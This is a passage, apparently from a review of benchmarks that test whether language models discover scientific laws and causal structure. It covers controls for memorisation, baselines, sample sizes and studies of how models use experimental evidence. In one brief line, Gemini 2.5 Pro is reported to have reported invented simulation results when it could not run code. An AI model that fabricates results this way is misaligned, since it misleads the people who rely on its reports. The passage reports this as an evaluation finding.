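The first column is the better evidence of memory. A model could use general knowledge to draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, but not to work out which variables were chosen for the Alarm graph.

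The newer graphs came from papers published after the models' training data ended. One of them, about Alzheimer's disease, has 11 variables. A method that builds a graph by questioning a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on this one. Lack of memory may not explain the whole drop, because the five experts who built the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version keeps any arrow that at least two of them supported. The zeros in the table are also hard to interpret. If questioning a model can recover about half of the Alzheimer's graph, a score of exactly zero on its arrows probably partly reflects how the memory test asks for them.

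*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models recalled many of the variable names in the popular Sachs dataset and far fewer in five others. It notes that a low recall score cannot rule out earlier exposure to a dataset.

### Changing the law

NewtonBench tests models only on altered laws, not on the originals. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, built both versions of each law, with the same inputs and the same description. They used 20 historical laws and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026. Nine models each received four observations that they had not chosen, and had to state the exact law:

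| | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Historical laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| Laws from 2026 papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. The result of zero on altered laws isn't strong evidence for this, because four observations are seldom enough to identify an altered law with several inputs. It does show that the 58.6% result on the original laws depended heavily on memory, since the models had the same amount of data in both cases.

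Better evidence that memory misleads models comes from the runs in which they chose their own experiments, with no preset limit. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, found 16.7% of the altered recent laws but only 1.7% of the altered historical ones. But the alterations to the historical laws may simply have been harder to discover, since the two collections were altered by different procedures.

A model that gives the textbook answer may still encode the evidence against it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines yes-or-no questions whose stated facts contradict common sense. In about half of cases, the models gave the answer that fits those facts, which is no better than guessing. But a probe, a tool that reads information from a model's internal activity, recovered that answer about 97% of the time. Failure on an altered law could therefore be partly a failure to output an answer the model has encoded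 internally, although these questions involved no experiments.

Success on an altered law can still depend on memory. *A-SR* (2026) points out that a transformed equation can keep recognizable parts and that the task description can give useful hints.

### Hiding names and context

Evaluators can also leave the law alone and remove the clues to what it is. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, took 97 problems from PHYBench and turned each into a simulator. The model can run up to 100 experiments to find the equation that links the inputs to the output. At each of four levels, it gets less information about the problem:

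| What the model is told | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the situation and variables | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Descriptions and names of the variables | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Names only, such as *m* or *v* | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Neutral labels, such as "var_1" | 31% | 28% | 12% |

The two stronger models succeeded about half as often at the last level as at the first. o4-mini's successful attempts averaged 7 experiments with the full description and 20 with neutral labels. Both models solved problems with ten or more variables only when they had the full description.

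The whole drop cannot be attributed to memory. With the full description, a model can in principle derive the equation from known physics without running an experiment, which is neither recall nor experimental discovery. Even names alone can help. If the inputs are *m* and *v* and the output is an energy, *mv*² is a sensible first guess, whether or not the model has seen the problem before.

On some other problems, a model succeeded with less information and failed with more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently. However, the percentages match whole numbers of the 97 problems, which suggests that each model tried each problem only once at each level of information. Chance may therefore explain many of these reversals.

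Discovery is also hard to separate from recall in tests on causal graphs. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced variable names with random animals, colours or atoms. On the Asia graph, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.62 for one method that relies on a language model and from 0.86 to 0.46 for another. PC, which uses only the data, scored 0.58. The paper does not attribute the falls to memory, because random names also remove meaning. Roy and Parbhoo mention a clearer warning sign from Corr2Cause, where fine-tuned models did well until the variables were renamed or rephrased. The names should have made no difference, because those questions depend only on logic.

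Two other studies try to detect or prevent recall. *DMCD* (2026) uses a chemical-plant dataset whose published graph already labels its variables *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on. A model that had memorized that graph should have been able to reproduce it from those labels, and the paper concludes that its model had not memorized it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps meaningful names but randomly joins many small, known relations into new graphs. The model can use what it knows about each relation but can't recall the whole graph.

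### Asking for the law before showing the data

The most direct check for recall is to ask the model for the law without giving it any data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for SciLaws-Bench in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* The benchmark has 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about eight million data points.

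Each problem comes in two versions. In the first, the model gets real data and looks for a formula that predicts unseen data better than the best published one. For most measures of error, its score is

fit = 1 − ½ × (model's error / best published formula's error),

with a minimum of zero, so 0.5 means a tie. A judge separately marks whether the formula is scientifically sensible, for example whether it stays positive where it must. In the second version, the model starts with no data and runs experiments on a simulator. The simulator's hidden equation is the published one with something added or changed, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. Recovering the published form earns half marks, and recovering the whole changed law earns full marks.

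For the memory check, Huang and colleagues gave each model only the variables' names, symbols, units, descriptions and typical ranges. They asked for the formula five times and counted it as recalled if at least three answers had the right form. All fourteen models recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption. For 46 others, no model recalled the formula, and some but not all models recalled the remaining 61. The problems are much less familiar to the models than textbook physics. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 28% of these formulas, compared with 59% of the equations from AI Feynman.

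Results for five of the fourteen models, each scored out of 100, were:

| Model | Formulas recalled | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Recovery of the changed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 34% | 51 | 83 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 49 | 81 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 41 | 77 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 21 | 56 | 33 |

GPT-6 recalled barely more formulas than GPT-5-mini but was far better at recovering changed laws, so remembering more formulas doesn't explain its lead.

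Memory helped with the published part of a law and apparently not with the rest:

| | Formulas all models recalled | Formulas no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the full changed law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Beat the best published formula on real data | 12% | 36% |

All fourteen models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law from the simulator, but none found how the simulator's version differed from it. GPT-6 again stands out, finding the full changed law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose formula no model recalled.

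The comparison between the two groups has some weaknesses. Famous formulas may also be simpler and therefore easier to recover from data. The published formula in the memory check isn't always the one behind the simulator, because Huang and colleagues chose the two by different criteria. Their count of full recoveries depends on a language model's judgment of whether anything is missing. On a five-level scale, that model gave the same mark as human experts 67% of the time, though it was seldom off by more than one level.

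A check for recall needs to withhold feedback as well as data. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and takes this as a sign of recall. But the model could have found some of them by trial and error, because it had 100 rounds of guesses and received the error of its best equation so far.

### Good formulas that models didn't submit

A formula can fit the data well and still make no scientific sense. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem and found that the model whose formula fit better also had the more valid formula in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. On data about how gold absorbs neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, but its formula included a second peak that is not in the data.

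The models also found better formulas than they submitted. The best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried scored, on average, 0.14 higher on fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among five of its own finished formulas. In 60% of cases, at least one of the other four was as good as its choice or better on both fit and validity, and strictly better on one of them.

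Hindsight explains part of the first gap, because Huang and colleagues ranked the formulas using data that the model couldn't see. In one problem, GPT-5.4-mini had measurements of a property of the proton at energies up to 1.83 on the scale used, and had to predict values up to 5.85. It tried several kinds of formula that fitted the measurements about equally well, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The model couldn't tell from the measurements which was right, so it had to choose on other grounds, such as what physics allows. Its choice scored 0.44, slightly worse than the best published formula but third among the fourteen models.

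### Private and newly published tasks

Wiemann and colleagues keep half of their worlds private, and DiG-bench keeps most of its games private, which prevents a model from learning the answers in advance. But a private task can still use a familiar law. If a private world used a force from a physics textbook, a model that remembered the textbook would have an advantage.

Private tasks can also leak when evaluators run them on a company's servers. Zečević and colleagues note that by using OpenAI's service they had agreed to let the company use their queries.

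Testing models on newly published laws offers similar protection without secrecy, but only until later models train on those laws. Zhao and colleagues accept a law only if both the journal article and the first preprint came out after the tested model's training data ended, and they can repeat their search for laws when testing later models. The COVID-19 graphs that Srivastava and colleagues used as new material date from February 2022, so current models' training data may well cover them. A newly published law can also have a very common form, which a model might guess from the description.

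### Is prior knowledge a legitimate part of science?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that it may be unfair to count a model's knowledge against it, since scientists also use what they have read. Most studies involve some familiar variables and some new ones, and a model that only remembers the familiar relations can still save a scientist work. When they gave the PC program a language model's graph as a starting point, F1 on the Alzheimer's graph rose to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the language model alone. The proton problem also supports their argument, since the measurements could not settle the question.

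The objection is right about what makes a model useful, but a high score that comes from memory is still weak evidence that the model could find a law nobody has written down. Prior knowledge helps discovery when it suggests hypotheses for the model to test, but hinders it when the model trusts that knowledge over the test results. For example, GPT-4.1 measured a force falling as 1/*r*¹·⁵ and still submitted Newton's law.

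Evaluators can therefore leave prior knowledge in place, as long as they know how much of a score it could explain. A model's recall baseline is the score it can reach from memory, without data or experiments. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 laws with data, and 40 of the same 60 without it. The model needed the data for at least 20 laws. It might also have been able to infer some or all of the other 40 from the data, so subtracting the baseline gives only a minimum for how many laws it can discover.

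The controls answer different questions:

| Control | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the law | whether the model follows data that contradict the textbook | it may expect every law to be altered, or recognize part of the new one |
| Hiding names and context | whether it can find an equation in bare numbers | a lower score may reflect lost meaning rather than lost memory |
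| Asking before any data | how far memory and guessing go by themselves | it may recognize the law once it sees the data |
| Private or new tasks | performance on tasks whose answers it hasn't seen | it may know the same law from elsewhere |

SciGame combines several of these approaches. It describes the original and altered versions identically and tests the model on each with no data, with fixed data, and with experiments the model chooses. Because only the data distinguish the two versions, a model that reliably got both right could not be relying on the textbook, or on the assumption that the textbook is always wrong.

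## Chance, human and full-information baselines

A recall baseline shows how far memory alone could take a model. Guessing earns marks too, and a perfect score may be impossible for anyone, so a raw score is hard to interpret until it has a floor and a ceiling. The usual way to place it between them is

normalised score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

In AutumnBench's masked-frame task, the learner picks one of six pictures, so a guesser is right one time in six. If a model scores 40%, its normalised score is

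(0.40 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.28,

or 28% of the way from guessing to perfect. A model that knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 40%. A negative result means that the model did worse than a guesser.

### Chance rates

On the four-object machine, a learner who doesn't know how many objects are causes chooses between two rules and 16 sets of causes. A guesser gets the rule right half the time, the causes one time in 16, and both one time in 32. Correcting for this changes how the results of Samiei and colleagues' adults look under the AND rule:

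| Group | Right rule | Normalised | Exact causes | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests | 82% | 0.64 | 69% | 0.67 |
| Watched a partner's tests | 69% | 0.38 | 45% | 0.41 |
| Proposed tests but saw a partner's results | 57% | 0.14 | 12% | 0.06 |

In raw percentages, every group did better on the rule than on the causes. After the correction for chance, the first two groups did about equally well on both. The correction is only approximate because it assumes that guesses are split evenly between AND and OR, and some people prefer OR. Someone who always answered OR would score 0% on AND machines and 100% on OR machines.

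The floor should be the best score a player can get without learning anything, which may be higher than one divided by the number of options. In ACED-QUERY, always answering "none" would get seven of the ten list questions right. AutumnBench's change-detection task also has a high floor, because Warrier and colleagues give partial credit for late answers. If a learner reports the change at *x* times the true time, with *x* above 1, the score is

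1.377 / (1 − *x*e^(−*x*)) − 1.178.

A report at twice the true time earns 0.71, one at three times earns 0.44, and an extremely late one earns about 0.20. A player who understood nothing could therefore let the game run, report a change at the end, and still get some credit. This makes a score of 0.40 weaker evidence of understanding on this task than on the masked-frame task.

### Random answers, random actions and random experiments

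A model that beats random answers has some information about the right answer, but that information may come from memory. Beating random actions shows that the model's moves serve the goal better than random ones. The ARC Prize Foundation calculates how often random play succeeds by mapping the states a player can reach in a level. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the chance of winning the first level of LS20 by random play at exactly 1 in 355. But a player can beat random actions just by being systematic. The runner-up in the 2025 preview competition scored 6.71% by keeping a map of the screens it had seen and exploring as much of the game as it could.

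A third baseline is a learner that chooses experiments at random but reasons well from the results. A model must beat this learner to show that its choice of experiments helped, and that can be hard. For example, if the learner knows that two of the four objects are causes and tosses a coin for each object to decide whether to put it on the machine, its first test yields 0.78 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for the best possible test.

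Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, isolate the choice of experiments by having the same program do everyone's inference. Each task is a simulated chemical reaction in which a catalyst turns one substance into another. There are 20 candidate mechanisms, including several in which the catalyst gradually stops working. In each of five rounds, the experimenter sets the starting concentrations. The program fits all 20 mechanisms to the noisy readings so far and reports how well each one fits. Whichever fits best after the fifth round counts as the answer, so a language model can affect the score only through its experiments. Over 200 reactions, these were some of the results:

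| Who chose the experiments | Correct mechanism |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| Nobody (five spread-out experiments, fixed in advance) | 46.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that uses earlier results to estimate which conditions tend to leave the least uncertainty. Here it had no information about the mechanisms.

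Picking a mechanism at random would be right 5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's normalised score is 0.59 with random picking as the baseline, but 0.27 with the fixed experiments as the baseline. The second score is lower because most of the apparent success comes from the fitting program and would have occurred with the fixed experiments too. GPT-5.4's experiments were about as useful as the fixed ones. Opus 4.7 got 104 reactions right, compared with 93 for the fixed experiments, a difference that could be due to chance.

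Another program did better than every language model. It simulated the mechanisms under 100 possible conditions and chose the one with the highest expected information gain.

A model might beat the fixed experiments without reasoning about chemistry. Kuroki and colleagues also ran the two Gemini models without describing the mechanisms, showing them only the labels M1 to M20 and how well each one fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 60.5%. It may have a good general strategy for choosing conditions that works without knowing what the rival mechanisms are.

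### BoxingGym

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, score experiments directly, by expected information gain. The benchmark has ten environments based on scientific models. In one, a disease spreads through a population, and the expected share infected by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*θt*),

where *θ* is the unknown infection rate. If the model counts cases very early, almost nobody is infected whatever the rate, and if it counts very late, almost everybody is. A count somewhere in between says much more about *θ*.

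One measure, called regret, compares the expected information gain of a model's experiment with that of the best of 100 random experiments. This standard is demanding, since an experiment with no regret is at least as good as all 100. But the calculation takes the true kind of law as given and measures only how much the experiment reveals about the unknown numbers in it. An experiment that would expose a wrong idea about the kind of law could therefore score poorly. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025.

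For predictions, the floor is a player who always guesses the average outcome that the environment would produce before any experiments. The standardised error is

(model's error − that player's error) / spread of outcomes,

so zero means no better than the average guess and negative numbers are better. GPT-4o, when told what each environment was about, had these errors:

| What the model predicts | Before experiments | After ten experiments |
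|---|---|---|
| Number of people infected | 0.54 | −1.06 |
| Population of peregrine falcons | 1.95 | −0.57 |
| Populations of predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| Whether students answer correctly | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| Length of dugongs at a given age | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Survival after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Strength of a signal at a given point | 0.30 | 0.59 |
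| Choices between sooner and later rewards | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Emotions after a gamble | 1.04 | 1.22 |

After ten experiments, GPT-4o beat the average guess in five environments and did worse in the other five. In four of those five, its error had grown. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes held on to a strong assumption despite the results, and sometimes read too much into a few observations. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the signal result varied so much between runs that it may not be a real failure.

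The scale has a floor but no common ceiling, because the lowest possible error differs between environments. The dugong score of −0.08 may be close to the limit despite its small size, because GPT-4o ended up between −0.06 and −0.09 in every version of that test. In two other environments, the moral dilemmas and the gambling game, a language model plays the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* leaves both out on the grounds that they test that language model's preferences rather than the experimenter's ability to discover a mechanism.

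### Programs that are not language models

A model can beat every random baseline and still do worse than ordinary software. The fairest comparison would give both exactly the same data. *LLM-AutoSciLab* comes fairly close, with a shared set of benchmarks and a limited number of experiments, though some of the programs worked from fixed datasets while the language model chose its own experiments. The table gives the share of laws recovered for NewtonBench and for a set of enzyme reactions, and the F1 score for networks of genes that switch each other on and off:

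| Method | NewtonBench | Enzyme reactions | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 6.5% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini with code | 7.4% | 0% | 55% |
| PySR | 24.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1% | 31.6% | – |
| GIES (a causal-discovery program) | – | – | 56% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 35.1% | 72% |

The conventional programs were clearly better than GPT-4o-mini at finding formulas and about equal to it on gene networks. Two other causal-discovery programs did worse than the language model on those networks, with F1 scores of 39% and 28%. LLM-AutoSciLab combines both approaches. Language models propose rival laws, the system runs experiments where the laws' predictions differ most, and PySR or another fitting program works out the details.

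The enzyme column compares methods that were tested on different sets of tasks. The percentages fit whole numbers of tasks only if the older methods were tested on 38 tasks, three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab on 57, 21 of them hard. On the easy tasks, Bayesian experimental design recovered 78% of the laws and LLM-AutoSciLab 56%. On the medium tasks they were nearly level, at 19% and 22%. LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage was on the hard tasks, where the laws fall outside the standard textbook forms.

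GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of NewtonBench's laws in the original tests, though with a different budget. But conventional software can still beat much newer models, as the PC program did against both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Deb and colleagues' noisy causal graphs.

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) compares a language-model agent with conventional methods on a related task, choosing successive experiments in two scientific domains. The conventional methods consistently did better. The agent's choices depended mainly on what it already knew and much less on the results it was getting. The paper recommends combining a language model's knowledge with a conventional method for choosing the next experiment.

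### Ceilings from perfect reasoning and known rules

A few noisy experiments may not be enough to identify the law, so a perfect score is often the wrong upper baseline. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) instead uses two ideal reasoners, which update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. One is given the results of the model's experiments, and the other chooses its own experiments.

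Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the true hypothesis a probability of 40%, while the first ideal reasoner gives it 70% and the second gives it 90%. The model lost 30 percentage points by reasoning badly about its results and another 20 by running less informative experiments. These figures need to be averages over many runs, since a model that jumps to conclusions will sometimes be right by luck.

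Filbry and colleagues found that models answering without extended reasoning generally broke the rules of probability when updating their beliefs. Recent reasoning models matched the ideal answer on problems with an exact solution, and came close on harder ones when they could run code. The test gives models the possible hypotheses and describes how each experiment works, so it doesn't show that they could have thought of the hypotheses themselves.

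For games, a model's own score when given the rules is a useful ceiling, because it still has to plan but doesn't have to discover the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly perfectly on DiG-bench with the rules, so poor planning alone can't explain most of its losses without them. If a model also fails with the rules, as GPT-5 usually did in Energy Dispatch, its failure without them is weak evidence about its ability to discover them.

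*ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison for people. It estimates the fewest actions a player who already understood a game would need and compares this with the best first attempt at each level. The difference is roughly the number of extra actions needed to discover the rules. It probably understates how many any one person would need, since the best attempts at different levels can come from different people.

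### What "human performance" means

Benchmarks define the human baseline very differently. In ARC-AGI-3 it is the median finisher on each level (the third-best, if four or five of the ten people finished), in AutumnBench it is the 80th percentile, and for Battleday and colleagues it is at least one first-time winner per game.

To see how much this matters, suppose that every person has a 30% chance of solving any given game:

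| Standard | Share of games that people "can solve" |
|---|---|
| Average score | 30% |
| 80th percentile of 20 people (about five must succeed) | 76% |
| At least two of ten people succeed | 85% |
| At least one of ten people succeeds | 97% |

The second row is the standard AutumnBench uses for tasks marked right or wrong, and the third is the standard a game had to meet to enter ARC-AGI-3. The people are equally good in every row. A model with the same 30% chance of success and one attempt per game would score about 30%, and would seem far behind people by every standard except the first. To compare models with people fairly, evaluators should either report the average person's score or give the model as many attempts as there were people.

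### How much a small sample can show

Suppose a model gets 11 of 20 tasks right. Its score is 55%, but another 20 tasks of the same kind might give a different result. A common formula for the range of plausible true rates is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% range. For 11 out of 20, the range runs from about 34% to 74%. For 110 out of 200, it runs from 48% to 62%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many tasks.

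Whether a score of 11 out of 20 is evidence of learning depends on the chance rate. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 34% to 74%. If each task has six options, even the bottom of the interval is about twice the chance rate. If the task is to choose between AND and OR, the interval includes the chance rate of 50%, and the model may have been guessing.

Many results in this field come from samples of about this size. Claude Opus 5 won 8 of the 20 games in DiG-bench's two hardest tiers, which is compatible with a true win rate from 22% to 61% on similar games. Even 200 tasks are too few to establish small differences. When Kuroki and colleagues gave nine models more explicit instructions for planning experiments, accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and the 95% range for every change included zero.

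Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. If a model plays six arrangements of the four-object machine four times each, the formula treats the results as 24 independent games. But a model that misunderstands one arrangement may fail it all four times, so the true uncertainty can be larger than the formula gives. Resampling whole tasks, with all attempts at each task kept together, is one way to calculate a range that accounts for this.

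## Studies of how models use the evidence they gather

Comparing a model's score with the right baselines shows how much it discovered, but not why it missed the rest. The model may have run the wrong experiments, or run the right ones and drawn the wrong conclusion. To find out which, researchers have to follow its attempts step by step.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven language models use evidence from their experiments on invented gene networks. Each network has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals that act on some of the genes, and three readings that depend on the genes. The model sees the readings but not how the network is connected, and names such as G012 mean nothing in real biology. Each network has one hidden fault, either a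 gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on, which pushes at least one reading out of its healthy range.

The model can run up to 31 experiments. It can block a gene, raise it to its maximum, partly reduce it or switch on a signal, and then see the new readings. It must name the fault before trying a repair and can't change that answer afterwards, so a successful repair can't influence the diagnosis.

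A repair can work without fixing the underlying fault. The companion paper on the environment, *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), prints a complete attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The model blocked the genes in groups of five, then tested single genes, and after 21 experiments wrongly concluded that G012 was stuck high. The actual fault was that G018 was stuck low. When the model blocked G012, every reading still returned to its healthy range, because the block compensated for the fault in G018.

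The table shows average scores on 20 networks of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half credit if it names the right gene or signal but the wrong kind of fault.

| | Abnormal readings repaired | Fault diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
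| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
| No repair attempted | 15% | – |

Every model did better at repair than at diagnosis, though for the weakest the difference could be due to chance. Repair is easier because the experiments run on the faulty network. If a model tests every gene, one of the tests may return a reading to normal, and the model then only has to repeat what worked. Even the simple program repaired 70% of the abnormal readings. The gap therefore makes a successful repair poor evidence that a model has found the cause, though it doesn't prove bad reasoning.

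The repair scores were corrected after a reviewer noticed that the original scoring program gave two-thirds credit for doing nothing when one of the three readings was abnormal. The table above uses the corrected scores, but a table in the paper's appendix may not. The appendix table lists a repair rate of 61% for GPT-4o over all difficulty levels, although the model's corrected scores at the three levels are 25%, 10% and 11%. According to a note added to the LUCA paper in November 2026, later fixes to the environment may also change some results.

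None of the seven models is among the strongest now available. In ACED-REPAIR, most of GPT-6 Astra's working fixes came with a correct explanation, so the gap may be smaller for newer models, although the two tests differ in many ways.

### Why the diagnoses were wrong

Running too few experiments does not seem to explain the models' wrong diagnoses. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better (GPT-4o averaged 7 per attempt and Opus 4.6 averaged 24), but extra experiments made no difference among attempts by the same model. Attempts with more experiments than the model's median led to the right diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for attempts with fewer.

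The models usually misdiagnosed the fault even when experiments could reveal it. Gogleva and colleagues know each network's wiring, so they could simulate every possible fault under every experiment. In 14 of the 60 networks, only the true fault would produce the initial readings. In 39, other faults would produce the same readings, but experiments could rule them out. The other 7 had at least one alternative fault that no experiment could rule out. The models got 31% of diagnoses right in the first group and 30% in the second.

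This analysis shows that someone who knew the wiring could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. The models had to work out the wiring as well, from the same 31 experiments. The LUCA paper lists as a limitation that two networks with different wiring and different faults might give identical results in all 31. Some of the failures may therefore have been unavoidable for any experimenter.

The models chose experiments only slightly better than random. On the 43 networks with at least one rival that could be ruled out, 24.1% of their experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of randomly picked experiments. Gogleva and colleagues link this weak preference to the confirmation bias that other researchers found in number-rule tasks.

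Poor choice of experiments can't be the whole explanation either, because in 91% of attempts on these networks the model ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis. Doing so takes little skill, since ten random experiments would include one about 88% of the time. But the model typically had this evidence with 16 more experiments still to come, and only 30% of the attempts that included a discriminating experiment ended in the right diagnosis.

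One discriminating result isn't always enough, however, because an experiment may rule out one rival and leave others. Networks with rivals had 2.3 on average. The evidence in the paper's main example is also weaker than one might expect. A model tested G008 in three ways, and each time the reading was closer to what the true fault predicted, yet 14 experiments later it diagnosed a fault in G008. None of its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis separated the two faults by the margin that Gogleva and colleagues require. A single-gene experiment it ran afterwards did, giving a reading of 0.60 where a fault in G008 predicted 0.79.

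### Testing the use of evidence directly

To see where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues took one real record from each of the 43 networks, nearly all from Opus 4.6, and cut each one off just before the diagnosis. They then questioned all seven models about these records, giving them less help each time. They also asked about single results out of context.

| What the model receives | Right answers, worst to best model | Expected from guessing |
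|---|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 97–100% | about 50% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% | about 50% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% | about 50% |
| The full record only | 37–77% | 2–3% |
| Its own experiments, in the original attempts | 9–58% | 2–3% |

Performance dropped sharply when the predictions were removed. When the models were told what each fault would lead to, they could find the decisive result among about 22 experiments and interpret it. When they had to work that out themselves, four of the seven did no better than chance could explain. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models struggle to predict what competing explanations imply. The same drop appeared with records from Qwen 3.5.

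The models were also poor at recognizing inconclusive results. When the predicted readings for both faults were almost the same, the models called the result inconclusive in 30% to 53% of answers. They usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the actual one.

The predictions came from a simulator that has the network's wiring built in, so they gave the models new information as well as saving them a calculation. A model without the predictions might fail because it reasons badly or because the record doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the network. The test by Filbry and colleagues, on which recent reasoning models did well, avoids that uncertainty because it gives models a description of how each experiment works. On its harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but had no way to run code, and it reported invented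 results. The gene-network test limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which leaves little room to work through a network of 20 genes by hand.

Qwen 3.5's results don't fit the explanation well. It named the right fault in 77% of records when choosing from around 40 possibilities, but in only 53% when choosing between the right fault and one rival. A model that can pick the right fault from 40 should be able to pick it from two. Being given a plausible rival seems to have misled it, which is a different problem from failing to work out predictions.

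### Testing a cause in both directions

Every model was more likely to give the right diagnosis when it had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause before answering. Diagnoses were right 71% of the time in these cases, 4% when the model had changed the cause's activity in only one direction, and 0% when it had never tested the cause.

This comparison might help because a gene stuck at high activity should barely respond when the model raises it, but should respond when the model blocks it. A healthy gene that affects the readings will usually respond to both. An experimenter can therefore often spot a stuck gene without knowing how the genes are connected.

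The models may also have suspected the right gene first and so tested it more thoroughly. Opus 4.6 tested only about a fifth of its targets in both directions, but it tested the true cause that way in 38 of 60 attempts, so it was probably already concentrating on that gene. Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. Instructing models to test every suspect in both directions would help separate them.

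Faults in signals are the clearest case of unused evidence. If a signal is permanently on, a test that switches it on changes nothing, and a model can see this without knowing anything about the genes. Gogleva and colleagues report 56 attempts on networks with this kind of fault. The models ran this test in 36 of them, but only one of the 56 attempts earned any credit for diagnosis, and it received half credit.

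### An audit of more than 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such failures on a larger scale. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or finding the layout of a hidden resistor network. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each run in two harnesses.

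To study the reasoning, they took a sample of traces from the harness that makes models write out their thoughts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them. It first marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. A program searched the resulting graphs for fixed patterns and found these:

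| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Some evidence is never used | 68% |
| Some hypothesis is never tested | 53% |
| A hypothesis changes after evidence against it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

A trace counts toward the 68% if it contains even one unused result, and the labelling instructions treat everything a tool returns as evidence, including a list of files. Longer traces are therefore more likely to count. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the most successful of the three models and used the most tools, had unused evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was also higher in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that require hypotheses (60%).

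The 26% is likewise a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the model's hypothesis, so it isn't the share of refutations that led to a revision. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% of traces contained a revision after contrary evidence and 23% contained a contradiction that the model left unresolved. An appendix gives 4% for the same kind of revision, which contradicts the paper's table and may come from an earlier draft.

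### How far the labels can be trusted

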